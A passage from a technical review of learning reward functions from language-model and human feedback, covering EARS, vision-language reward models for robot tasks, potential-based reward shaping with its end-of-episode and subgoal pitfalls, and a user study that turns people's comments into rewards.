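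Suppose trajectory A has 2 more critical cases than trajectory B but 10 fewer days of lockdown, and the labeller prefers B. Then two cases are worse than 10 days of lockdown, so one case is worse than 5 days. In the next pair, A has 1 more case and 10 fewer days of lockdown, and the labeller prefers A, so one case is less bad than 10 days. Asking about one case against 12 days would add nothing because the answer is already known, but asking about one case against 7 days would narrow the range. EARS looks for pairs like this by computing the lowest and highest difference in return allowed by the weights consistent with the earlier answers. It counts a pair as informative only if these two differences have opposite signs.

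Each label is an inequality between weighted sums. If w is the list of weights and Φ a trajectory's list of feature totals, the weights must satisfy

w · (Φ of the preferred trajectory − Φ of the rejected one) ≥ 0.0001

for every label, with each weight between −1 and 1. The small number on the right rules out setting all the weights to zero. Finding numbers that satisfy a list of such inequalities is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

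The linear program suits a labeller whose answers hardly vary. It uses only the order of each pair, so consistent labels don't push the weights up without limit, whereas they would under the Bradley–Terry model. But it can't allow for mistakes, because no weights can satisfy two contradictory labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues return to the Bradley–Terry model for labels with simulated noise.

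### How well EARS matches the true reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test EARS on two programmed rewards in each of the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators. They report TAC, a rank correlation that measures how similarly the learned and true rewards rank the same trajectories. If there are no ties, a TAC of 0.8 means the two rewards order 90% of trajectory pairs the same way, and a TAC of 0.2 means they do so for 60%.

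The alternative to EARS is direct prompting, in which a language model reads the same description and writes the reward as Python code. The table gives the average TAC over three runs for five of the six rewards. Unlike the realistic description, the detailed one states how much of one aim to give up for a given gain in another.

| True reward | Direct prompting, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct prompting, detailed | EARS, detailed |
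|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, second | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, first | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, second | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS has its largest advantage on the first glucose reward, which penalises unhealthy blood sugar and, to a lesser extent, insulin use. Results for direct prompting also vary a lot between runs on this reward, averaging 0.27 with a standard error of 0.29. Both methods do very well on the second traffic reward, which is just the average speed of all vehicles. On the first traffic reward, EARS does worse than direct prompting with the realistic description, and neither method comes close to the true reward.

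The sixth reward, the first of the two for the pandemic, was also hard. Neither method exceeded 0.43 with the realistic description. With the detailed description, EARS reached 0.32 and direct prompting reached at most 0.14.

To test EARS with better labels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran it on 2,000 labels generated from the true reward, with enough noise added that the better trajectory was preferred about 90% of the time on average. TAC was 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic rewards, well above the results with Gemini's labels, so much of the loss in that simulator probably comes from the labelling. For the glucose rewards, TAC was 0.74 and 0.71, below the results with Gemini's labels, which had no added noise.

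The results with true labels probably look somewhat better than they should. The true reward requires real transitions, so it cannot be used to score an imagined list of totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fitted a mapping between the two, using the same trajectories on which they later computed TAC.

The choice of features matters a great deal. When EARS used the simulator's raw observations instead of the features that Gemini designed, TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one glucose reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. Many of the observed quantities are irrelevant to the aims, and EARS wasted comparisons on them. Using imagined trajectories did not seem to be a handicap. With true labels, EARS needed far fewer comparisons than a neural network that learned a reward from real trajectories.

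Even the realistic descriptions mention nearly every term in the true reward, because the language model that wrote them had seen a summary of it. For example, the description of the first pandemic reward includes a warning against tightening restrictions while infections are low. A health official might not think of this before watching an agent do it, so EARS would probably score lower with descriptions from real stakeholders.

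The second pandemic reward is also a weaker test than it appears. Its formula penalises strictness, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarise it as encouraging strict lockdowns even when infections are low. It differs from the first reward only by omitting the extra penalty for tightening restrictions when few people are infected, and in both of its descriptions the goal is to keep restrictions as low as possible. A labeller could therefore do well on this reward by relying on common sense.

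### Direction of progress and the final goal

Several papers on robot manipulation look at the learned reward within a single run. They mostly use Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and so on. Meta-World's programmed rewards rise as the arm gets closer to finishing the task.

*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of training a reward model that scores camera images by how well they match a written goal. Each method fine-tuned the same vision-language model on 132 expert demonstrations. The training signal came from the timing of the images, not from language-model labels, on the assumption that later images in a demonstration match the goal better than earlier ones.

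The simplest objective, called a triplet loss, did best on average. If S is the similarity between an image and the goal, the loss for a pair of images is

loss = max(0, S(earlier) − S(later) + 0.3)

If the earlier image scores 0.4 and the later one 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Training pushes the scores further apart until the gap reaches 0.3, where the loss is zero.

Roy and colleagues tested the models on three tasks left out of the training data. One test measured how often, in pairs of moments from random and clumsy runs, the model gave the higher score to the moment with the higher programmed reward. The other measured how well ranking the moments of an expert run by score reproduced their order in time. The table shows the results for the triplet loss with three camera views combined.

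| Task | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with time in expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 76% | 0.95 |
| Open a drawer | 67% | 0.90 |
| Open a door | 65% | 0.07 |

On the first two tasks, the learned reward rises almost steadily as the expert gets closer to the goal. It is much less reliable on poor runs, where guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The correlation in the last column measures how closely the learned reward tracks elapsed time. It reflects agreement with the programmed reward only indirectly, on the assumption that an expert's true reward keeps rising.

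Ranking poor behaviour is also hard for labellers that compare whole runs. In Tu and colleagues' button-pressing experiments, GPT-4o-mini at first agreed with the programmed reward on only 58% of pairs. In many pairs both runs failed, for example with one arm drifting upwards and the other moving back and to the left. The programmed reward always ranks one run higher, but a person would struggle to say which arm was closer to succeeding.

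Tu and colleagues also asked the same language model to improve on the run it had preferred in each pair by writing a new list of positions from the same starting point. On average, these invented runs scored higher on the programmed reward than the runs the model had preferred. Some were physically impossible, but the success rate was much lower when the reward model was trained without the invented runs.

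In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to label robot videos. They recorded an expert program performing 45 Meta-World tasks, the same program stopping after half the stages, and an arm moving at random. The model learned to rank the expert run above the half-finished one, and the half-finished run above the random one. On five new tasks, its labels matched the programmed reward's labels 97.4% of the time on average.

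Liu and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.72 with the ground truth for VLP, compared with 0.41 for the best of the earlier vision-language rewards. These numbers are not comparable, because the first is a correlation between two sets of labels and the second is between two sets of rewards. The VLP figures are hard to interpret even by themselves. For closing a drawer, 96% of the labels were right but the correlation was only 0.44. It would have been about 0.92 if both answers had been equally common, so perhaps one answer was much more common than the other, or the two figures come from different pairs.

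Policies trained on a reward model fitted to 100 VLP labels succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.9% when the 100 labels were computed from the programmed reward. The difference was largest for pressing a button (90.1% compared with 72.6%), although VLP agreed least with the programmed reward on this task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the programmed reward does not accurately represent the goal of some tasks. If so, some of the labels counted as errors may favour the run closer to success.

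Tu and colleagues also found that the reward model closer to the programmed reward produced a policy that succeeded less often. That model came from PEBBLE, an established method that in their experiments learned from labels computed with the programmed reward. They compared it with their own reward model, which learned from GPT-4o-mini's feedback. They suggest that the programmed reward may be less useful for learning, or that the invented runs made training more stable.

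Success rates are even harder to interpret when the agent and the reward model learn together, as they did in Tu and colleagues' experiments. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) warns that the agent may behave well even though a new agent trained on the finished reward model would fail to learn the task. Liu and colleagues fitted the reward model first and then trained a policy on it, so their results do not have this problem.

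The learned rewards therefore seem to capture the final goal well in broad terms, but it is less clear how much of the detail they capture. Liu and colleagues gave their labeller instructions that named the wrong colour for the object, and it was right 97.0% of the time, the same as with the correct colour. They present this as a strength, but a labeller that ignores colour would be of little use to someone who wants the robot to open the green drawer and leave the red one closed.

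### Trade-offs between aims

The two rewards that EARS recovers worst both combine several aims, with relative weights that few people would guess. At each step, the first pandemic reward subtracts up to 0.1, depending on how strict the lockdown is, and 10 times the share of the population that is critically ill. It also subtracts a political penalty whenever restrictions go up by a level while infections are low. If nobody is infected, this penalty is 10. One such increase therefore lowers the total reward as much as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown, and an episode has only 192 steps.

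According to the realistic description, the agent should be "very hesitant" about such increases. A labeller can infer from this that the increases are bad, but not that one of them is worse than half an episode of lockdown. To compare the two, it has to rely on its own estimate of how bad each one is.

The first traffic reward has a similar problem. It gives up to 1 point per step for keeping all traffic at the target speed. A car that follows another at half the minimum time gap lowers the reward by 0.05 points, the same as all the traffic running 5% below the target speed. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore allow some tailgating if it speeds up the traffic enough. Under the realistic description, speed is desirable only if nobody follows unsafely, so a labeller who takes it literally would reject the same behaviour.

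The description also penalizes crashes more heavily than the formula does. Under the formula, a run earns nothing for the step with the crash but keeps its points from earlier steps, while under the description the whole attempt counts for nothing. A fast run that crashes near the end could therefore rank high under the true reward and last under the learned one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain the poor result on this reward, but these differences may account for part of it.

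EARS scored about the same with both kinds of description on most rewards, even though the detailed ones state the exchange rates. The detailed description of the first pandemic reward correctly states that raising the share of critical cases by 0.01 is as bad as going from no restrictions to the strictest lockdown for the same time. EARS gained most from the detailed descriptions on the first traffic reward, where its TAC rose to 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. One possible reason the exchange rates didn't help more is that they refer to quantities in the true formula, while the labeller sees totals of features that Gemini invented in a separate conversation. The labeller would have to convert between the two to apply the rates.

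### Timing and relative size

EARS discards most information about timing, because an imagined trajectory contains only totals. Suppose one government raises restrictions three times before an outbreak and another raises them three times during it. They look identical to the labeller unless one of the features counts increases made while infections are low. If Gemini does not propose such a feature in the first stage, adding more comparisons cannot recover the difference in timing.

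A reward model that scores individual steps can represent timing, but labels on whole segments don't show which step deserves the credit. Tu and colleagues plotted the learned reward over two button-pressing runs. In one, an expert arm pressed the button and stayed there. In the other, the arm slid off after pressing the button, so the button sprang back. The reward model trained with their full method roughly followed the programmed reward in both runs. Reward models from two reduced versions of the method made errors. The one trained only on the language model's invented runs had an unexpected peak at step 146, and the one trained without those invented runs kept the reward high from step 130 to step 145. This evidence is thin because it comes from two runs of one task and the learned and programmed rewards were compared by eye.

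Timing may also explain the poor result for opening a door in Roy and colleagues' experiments, where the arm has to reach the handle before it can swing the door. With the camera views combined, none of the six training objectives gave a correlation with time above 0.15. Having two stages can't fully explain this, because opening a drawer also takes two and the triplet loss reached 0.90 there. *PRIMT* (2025) adds altered versions of past runs to the training data, which is meant to improve the timing of learned rewards by helping the reward model identify which steps affected the outcome.

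The relative size of rewards is even harder to recover. The triplet loss penalizes any gap smaller than 0.3 between an earlier and a later image, whether the arm has moved a centimetre or finished the task in between. The training data doesn't distinguish large improvements from small ones, so the size of each step in the learned reward depends mostly on how the network represents the images.

Labellers can also misjudge amounts that are plainly visible in a trajectory. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) had language models compare runs in Darkroom, a grid world with one goal square. Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly because they could not reliably count how often the agent was on the goal square. GPT-4.1 received the same prompt, wrote a short Python program to count, and labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. This kind of error should be rare with current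 models, which routinely use such tools.

But perfect counting gives only the right order, which is sometimes not enough. The first glucose reward subtracts 10 trillion if the patient dies. A learned reward can use a far smaller penalty and still get a perfect TAC, as long as it ranks every fatal run last. Suppose that the returns of non-fatal runs lie between −100 and 0, and the learned reward gives −101 to any run in which the patient dies. One treatment always has a return of −20. Another has a return of −10 if the patient survives but kills 5% of patients, so its expected return under the learned reward is 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−101) = −14.6. An agent trained on this reward would choose the second treatment. In the realistic description, preventing death outweighs everything else, but the labeller in EARS judges only outcomes that involve no chance, so we cannot learn from the labels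 how small a risk of death is acceptable.

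## Can reward shaping stop wrong labels from changing the best policy?

For some tasks the true reward is available but hard to learn from. A simulator can check whether a robot arm has opened a door, for instance, but the arm gets no reward until it first succeeds by chance. A language model could score the attempts before then, but if those scores are used as rewards, errors in them can make the wrong behaviour optimal. Training can instead keep the task reward and add the scores only as a potential. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem implies that wrong scores could then slow learning but not change which policy is best.

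### A language model's scores as a potential

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba propose using a language model's feedback to shape the reward of an agent that works through a plan. The language model splits the task into subgoals. At every step, it reads a short description of the state and estimates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. Multiplying this estimate by a positive constant c gives the potential Φ. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that the optimal policies stay the same for any bounded potential, however wrong the estimates are. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) has a similar proof for a model that estimates a robot's progress. Both proofs assume a trajectory that never ends.

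Hounwanou and colleagues checked the result on an example with three states in a row. The agent can move forward from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, where the episode ends. The last move gives a reward of 1. In either of the first two states, the agent can instead return to the first state for a reward of −0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving forward twice gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the highest possible. Moving forward remained the best policy under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

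One of their figures doesn't fit the theorem, however. If the potential is 1 in every state, the best return should fall by the potential of the starting state, from 0.90 to −0.10. Their table gives 0.71, because

0.90 − 1 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.71

The extra 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state. This term, which Hounwanou and colleagues describe as a vanishing tail, vanishes only if the trajectory goes on forever. It remains here because the trajectory stops after two steps.

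### What is left when an episode ends

The leftover term can change the optimum because it depends on when and where the agent stops. Suppose the potential is −3 in every state of the same example. Moving forward twice has a shaped return of 0.9 + 3 − 0.81 × 3 = 1.47. An agent that alternates between moving forward and going back never reaches the final state. Its true return is −0.47, but its shaped return is −0.47 + 3 = 2.53, so the best policy under the shaped reward is never to finish. The same happens with any constant potential below about −1.7.

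Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce negative potentials, but positive potentials can still change the best policy if an episode can end in more than one way, as in Grześ's example with two goals.

Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, which removes the leftover term. In the example with a potential of −3, finishing then has a shaped return of 3.90, and never finishing still has 2.53. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping gives the agent a state's potential when it arrives and takes it back on the next move. There is no next move at the end of an episode, so without Grześ's change the agent would keep whatever it received on arrival.

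A zero potential at the end also has a drawback. If only the goal gives a reward, all failed attempts from the same start have the same total return, however close they came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points this out, and its method keeps nonzero potentials at the end. The individual steps of a failed attempt still provide information, because moves towards a higher potential earn more than moves away from it.

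*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) also notes that time limits leave the same kind of term. With a discount factor of 0.99, this term is 61% of the last state's potential after 50 steps but less than 1% after 500, so it matters mainly in short episodes.

### When the subgoal changes

The potential of Hounwanou and colleagues depends on the current subgoal g as well as the state. Their shaping term for a move from s to s′ is

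γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the same subgoal in both halves. Suppose the agent pursues subgoal A for two steps and subgoal B for the next two. Writing Φ_A and Φ_B for the potentials under each subgoal, the discounted shaping terms are

[γΦ_A(s₁) − Φ_A(s₀)] + [γ²Φ_A(s₂) − γΦ_A(s₁)] + [γ³Φ_B(s₃) − γ²Φ_B(s₂)] + [γ⁴Φ_B(s₄) − γ³Φ_B(s₃)]

= −Φ_A(s₀) + γ²[Φ_A(s₂) − Φ_B(s₂)] + γ⁴Φ_B(s₄)

Setting the potential to zero at the end removes the last term but not the one in the middle. The shaping reward uses the potential for A when the agent arrives in s₂ and the potential for B when it leaves, so the two no longer cancel. The difference is usually positive, because the agent has just completed A and barely started on B, so it acts as a bonus for completing a subgoal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectories are preferred even if the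 agent can collect it only once.

For example, suppose the goal is three steps away and worth 1, so the direct route has a true return of 0.81. The language model's plan starts with a pointless subgoal, touching a wall two steps away, which delays the goal to the fifth step and lowers the true return to 0.66. If c is 1 and the state at the wall scores 1 for touching the wall and 0.2 for reaching the goal, the middle term adds 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.65. The detour then totals 1.31 and the direct route 0.81, before subtracting the same starting potential from both.

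Pointless subgoals are common, at least with small planners. Hounwanou and colleagues had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 plan 20 grid-world tasks. The plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in a hand-written solution. Replanning adds another leftover term whenever the language model replaces an unfinished subgoal.

The corrected shaping term uses the subgoal that will be active in the next state, g′:

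γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The potentials in between then cancel. The theorem requires this form if the subgoal is part of the state, as it is in the proof. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also updates both terms, using a potential that depends on all the states visited so far.

In the corrected form, completing a subgoal can bring a penalty. If the agent's score for the wall was 0.9 just before touching it and the next subgoal starts at 0.2, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.72. This penalty doesn't change the best policy, but it discourages the agent from completing the subgoal while it is still learning. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the potential would fix this, since the same move would then earn 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.18.

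*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that an earlier method for converting other rewards into potential-based form, which was meant to preserve the optimal policy, could change it. They proposed reducing the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training, so that only the task reward remains.

Hounwanou and colleagues have no evidence yet on whether their scores speed up learning. They set c to zero in their only training experiment, because calling the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent also never got past its first subgoal, because the program that decided when a subgoal was complete looked for fixed phrases, and the plans used different wording.

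### Score differences without a task reward

Lin and colleagues, whose grid-world agents have to fetch keys and open doors, also turn a language model's comparisons into a score for each state. They use the change in score as the reward:

reward = σ(s′) − σ(s)

This resembles potential shaping, but it lacks the discount factor in front of σ(s′), and there is no task reward underneath. A little algebra shows what the agent is really optimising:

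σ(s′) − σ(s) = (1 − γ)σ(s′) + [γσ(s′) − σ(s)]

The part in brackets is potential shaping, so over an infinite discounted horizon it doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining term is the score multiplied by 1 − γ, so the best policy is the same as if the agent received the score directly as its reward. Wrong scores can therefore change the best policy. If the labeller consistently scores a dead end above the goal, the best policy is to go to the dead end and stay there.

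Score differences do avoid a problem with direct scores, which can reward an agent for idling beside the exit. With score differences, the agent earns nothing by standing still. In the formula, ending the episode in a state is worth the same as staying there forever and collecting (1 − γ) times that state's score at every step, so the agent loses nothing by finishing.

The method's main advantage is that moves the labeller is unsure about earn almost no reward. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this in the world with two locked doors. They made the rankings contradictory in one part of the map, and the scores there flattened while those elsewhere still rose towards the goal. If the score were used directly as the reward, the agent would still receive some reward in the flattened part, but the amount would be unrelated to progress. The method protects only against inconsistent mistakes, because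 a labeller that always gives the same wrong answer produces a large reward for the wrong move.

The experiments used five agents for each method, on three grid worlds and three simulated robotics tasks. In the grid worlds, agents trained on score differences learned fastest and reached the highest final performance when the labels came from GPT-4, Llama-3 70B or a program given the right ranking. With labels from the weaker models Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, agents failed in both worlds with locked doors, whether they received score differences or direct scores. If many of the weaker models' mistakes came from overlooking the key, those mistakes would have been consistent, and score differences could not have neutralised them.

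The differences on the robotics tasks were small. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, direct scores did better than score differences with the two weak labellers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which asked the labeller to compare the robot's speed in two successive states. The weak labellers then rewarded speeding up, when the robot only needed to keep moving forward.

Score differences were also easier to tune. Most of these experiments subtracted a fixed penalty at every step, because agents exploited both kinds of reward without one. In the world with one locked door, agents trained on score differences learned with a range of penalties, but many of the same penalties stopped agents trained on direct scores from learning. With score differences, discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step could replace the penalty.

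### Shaping from images

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep the task reward. Their robot arm earns 1 per step once the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. A small vision-language model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the written goal. From its answers they train a scoring network, and the potential is

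Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(score), or 0 if the episode has ended

The sigmoid maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward for success. If the potential just before success were 2, the successful step would earn 1 − 2 = −1. The best policy would stay the same, but the agent would get a penalty for succeeding.

The arm explores new situations as it learns, so Müller and Kudenko keep collecting labels and retraining the network, which changes the potential during training. A state could then have one potential when the arm arrives and another when it leaves, and this would produce a remainder like the one from changing subgoals. They therefore recompute the shaping rewards of all stored moves after each update.

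They compared this with adding the learned score directly to the task reward. The table shows what share of the labels were correct and how the agents performed compared with agents trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Correct labels | Score as a potential | Score as an extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75% | Better | Better |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70% | Better | Interfered with learning |
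| Flip a light switch | 60% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 55% | Better | Better |

On the button task, agents with the potential even reached the best policy sooner than agents with a detailed hand-written reward. The extra reward hurt performance on the burner task, where 70% of the labels were correct, but helped on the window task, where only 55% were. Overall label accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a learned score is safe to use as a reward, presumably because it matters which pairs the labeller gets wrong.

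On the drawer-opening and door-opening tasks, the labels were 48% and 49% accurate, no better than chance. The potential still helped slightly, while the extra reward could make agents perform worse than they did with the task reward alone. Much of the labelling error came from a bias toward the second image, which the labeller chose for 81 to 94% of pairs on the button, window, drawer and door tasks. Müller and Kudenko present the images in random order, so these answers mostly contradict each other and make the potential flatter without favouring particular states.

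A labeller that is consistently wrong is the hardest test of the guarantee. Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door task with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Shaping clearly sped up learning at accuracies of 60% and above. Below 50%, shaped agents did worse early in training than agents without shaping, as expected when the potential points away from the door. They still learned to open it, even when every label was wrong.

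Agents with shaping eventually did better than agents without it at every level of label accuracy. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential makes the arm explore more, which raises its chance of finding the reward. An improvement over the task reward alone is therefore weak evidence that the labels were accurate.

The results also depend on the agent finding the true reward at some point. Many agents without shaping never opened the door or pressed the button during training. Until an agent first succeeds, only the potential distinguishes one move from another, so wrong labels fully control what it learns. In a harder task, a bad potential could keep the agent away from the goal indefinitely, even though reaching it would still be the best policy.

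### Language agents and whole responses

Language models that carry out long tasks face the same shortage of reward, since they usually get feedback only on whether the whole task succeeded. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to judge the agent's progress. They derive a list of milestones with values between 0 and 1 from one successful expert run, and the judge picks the furthest milestone the agent has reached. Across seven judges and two text-based environments, one with household tasks and one with science experiments, the judges picked the correct milestone 75% of the time. When asked which of two situations was further along, they were right 93% of the time.

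Adding the changes in these values to the task reward raised success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points in all six comparisons. Some of the gain may come from how training assigns credit rather than from the judge's information, because agents with the judge received a value for every step, while agents without it received one verdict for the whole run.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately give up policy invariance. They use one discount factor in the shaping term and a smaller one to add up the rewards, so the intermediate potentials don't cancel and early progress earns more. The potential of the final state also stays in the return, and that term alone can change which agent training favours. Without discounting, an agent that succeeds 35% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing would average 0.7, because each success earns 1 from the task and 1 from the potential. An agent that always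 gets 80% of the way but never succeeds would average 0.8, so training would favour it.

Potential shaping can do little to help a language model that receives one reward per response. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trains a shaping score for such a model and says that the score preserves the optimal policy. The score is meant to be a sum of potential differences, one for each word or word fragment the model writes. Without discounting, this sum equals the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. Chu does not set the potential of finished responses to zero, so this potential acts as a second reward for the response. If it were zero, shaping would add the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt and could not help the model learn which to prefer.

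Chu reports that shaping raised the trained model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 84.3% to 90.8%. The shaped reward may well be useful, but it can change which response gets the highest reward. The base reward in this work is a learned reward model, so even a correct potential would have preserved that model's mistakes.

Multiplying rewards is an alternative for tasks with checkable answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model on a language model's comparisons of reasoning, using only solutions with correct answers. They then combined its score with a check of the final answer:

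reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (0.8 + 0.2 × sigmoid(score))

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however good the reasoning, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policies, in the sense that if the model can answer every question correctly, the best policy still does so. However, that policy must now also use the reasoning that scores highest.

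A model that cannot answer every question correctly may have to choose between higher accuracy and higher-scoring reasoning. A model that is right 75% of the time with top-scoring reasoning gets an average reward of up to 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time with low-scoring reasoning may get only 0.72. The possible loss of accuracy is limited because a policy's average reward is always between 0.8 and 1 times its accuracy. The policy with the highest reward is therefore at least 80% as accurate as the most accurate one. In the experiments, accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than with training on the answer check alone.

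### A true reward to protect

All these guarantees require a true reward that is already available. Müller and Kudenko have one because the door's location is available from the simulator, and Zhang and colleagues have one because a program can check the answer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes methods that add to a task reward from methods that replace it. Most reward models trained on a language model's labels replace it, because nobody has a formula for a good summary or a harmless answer. For these models, the shaping theorem does not guarantee that wrong labels will leave the best policy unchanged.

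Shaping prevents correct labels as well as wrong ones from changing the best policy, so that policy depends only on what the task reward measures. If the task reward measures only whether the door opens, an arm that wrenches it open and breaks the hinge gets as much reward as one that opens it gently. A labeller may rightly prefer the gentle arm, but if its scores enter only as a potential, they cannot make gentleness part of the best policy. An engineer who wants the arm to be gentle has to include gentleness in the reward itself, and if the labels are the only source for that part of the reward, the best policy again depends on whether they are right.

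## How well do the learned rewards agree with people?

When nobody has a formula for the reward, only people can judge whether the labels are right. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, ran one of the fullest studies with human participants. They had 26 people criticise an agent's path in their own words, then used GPT-4o to turn the comments into labels for a reward model, so the labels were meant to reflect the participants' judgements rather than GPT-4o's own.

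### Turning comments into rewards

The agent crosses a grid of 50 squares that stands for a house. It takes ten steps, each right or up, and should follow a target path that only the participants can see. Household objects such as a chair and a clock serve as landmarks. After each attempt, a participant types a comment, for example "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." GPT-4o receives the comment, the agent's path and the positions of the landmarks. It then lists the squares the comment refers to and labels each one 1 (on the target path) or 0 (off it).

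The reward model keeps a separate estimate for every square. Each square starts as if it had half a label of 0 and half a label of 1, so its estimated reward is 0.5. Two labels of 1 raise the estimate to 2.5/3, or 0.83. The agent computes the path with the highest total estimated reward and tries it next. Because it always finds the best path under the learned reward, any remaining mistakes come from the reward model, not from the agent's failure to learn.

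Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared comments with four other kinds of feedback, two from people and two from a program that knew the target. Each run had four rounds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the agent learns from | Exact target path after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, with instructions to participants | Labels for the squares mentioned | 25.5% |
| Comments, without instructions | Labels for the squares mentioned | 0% |
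| Comparisons | A person's choice between two paths | 0% |
| Sentiment | One score for the whole path, based on the tone of a comment | 0% |
| True reward per path | The number of correct squares | 0% |
| True reward per square | Whether each visited square is on the target path | 25.0% |

The agent has at most 1,024 paths to choose from, so a success rate of 25.5% (13 of 51 runs) is far above chance. But the near-tie in the table doesn't show that comments are as good as the true reward. After four rounds, agents given the true reward for each square strayed less from the target on average, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

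The study's p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are, because the tests treat all runs as independent. Each person commented either with instructions or without, so the 51 runs came from only some of the 26 participants, and one person who writes clear comments can improve several runs. The same problem affects the test showing an advantage of comments with instructions over comparisons (p = 0.002).

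Instructions produced correct labels 70.6% of the time, and comparisons 63.7%. Part of this gap arises because the comparison method gives the same label to every square that appears in only one of the two paths, so a person can choose the better path and still mislabel some of its squares.

### What the instructions changed

Without instructions, participants often wrote things the language model could not use. One told the agent to follow the gray path to the star, but finding the path and the star was the agent's task. The instructions asked participants to identify squares by step number or nearby furniture, and to say which were good or bad. They also told participants not to mention earlier attempts or give directions such as "turn right later".

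Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that the instructions, two paragraphs of advice, raised label accuracy by 19.1%. Without them, accuracy was about 59% if the increase is relative, or about 52% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the improvement was large, and comments made without the instructions did no better than comparisons.

The instructions also made the comments easier to interpret. When five language models translated the same comments into labels, at least three agreed on 48.5% of the labels without instructions and 73.3% with instructions. Agreement was a good sign of accuracy, since 84% of the labels that all five models produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one produced.

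Different people still produced quite different labels. The researchers measured the overlap between two people who had commented on the same rooms by dividing the number of labels the two shared by the total number of different labels they produced. The average overlap was 0.10 without instructions and 0.22 with them. These figures overstate the disagreement, because people can mention different squares without contradicting each other. If two people each label six squares correctly and have two in common, the overlap is 2/10, or 0.20.

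Stronger language models made better use of the same comments. With instructions, 9.8% of runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the exact path, compared with 31.4% of runs with Perplexity's Sonar-reasoning. These models are now old. The test may also understate the value of a better model, because participants wrote their later comments about paths the GPT-4o agent had taken, which another model's agent might never have tried.

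### Why comments can beat the true reward at first

The agent's error fell by 42% after one comment from a participant with instructions. This was a larger drop than after one round of true reward per square, because a comment can refer to squares the agent has not visited.

If four of the ten squares on the agent's first path are correct, the true reward confirms those four and rules out the other six, but it does not directly identify the six target squares that the agent missed. A participant who can see the target path may point out several of them. The comments' advantage therefore comes from covering more squares, not from greater accuracy, since the true reward contains no wrong labels. By the fourth round, the true reward had overtaken the comments.

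Two further tasks call for similar caution because one of the researchers wrote all the feedback. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. Ten comments raised the agent's reward by 40%, though it stayed below that of an agent trained on the true reward. Ten comparisons raised it much less. Maps of the learned rewards suggest a reason. The comments produced a small area of high reward around the target, while the comparisons produced large areas.

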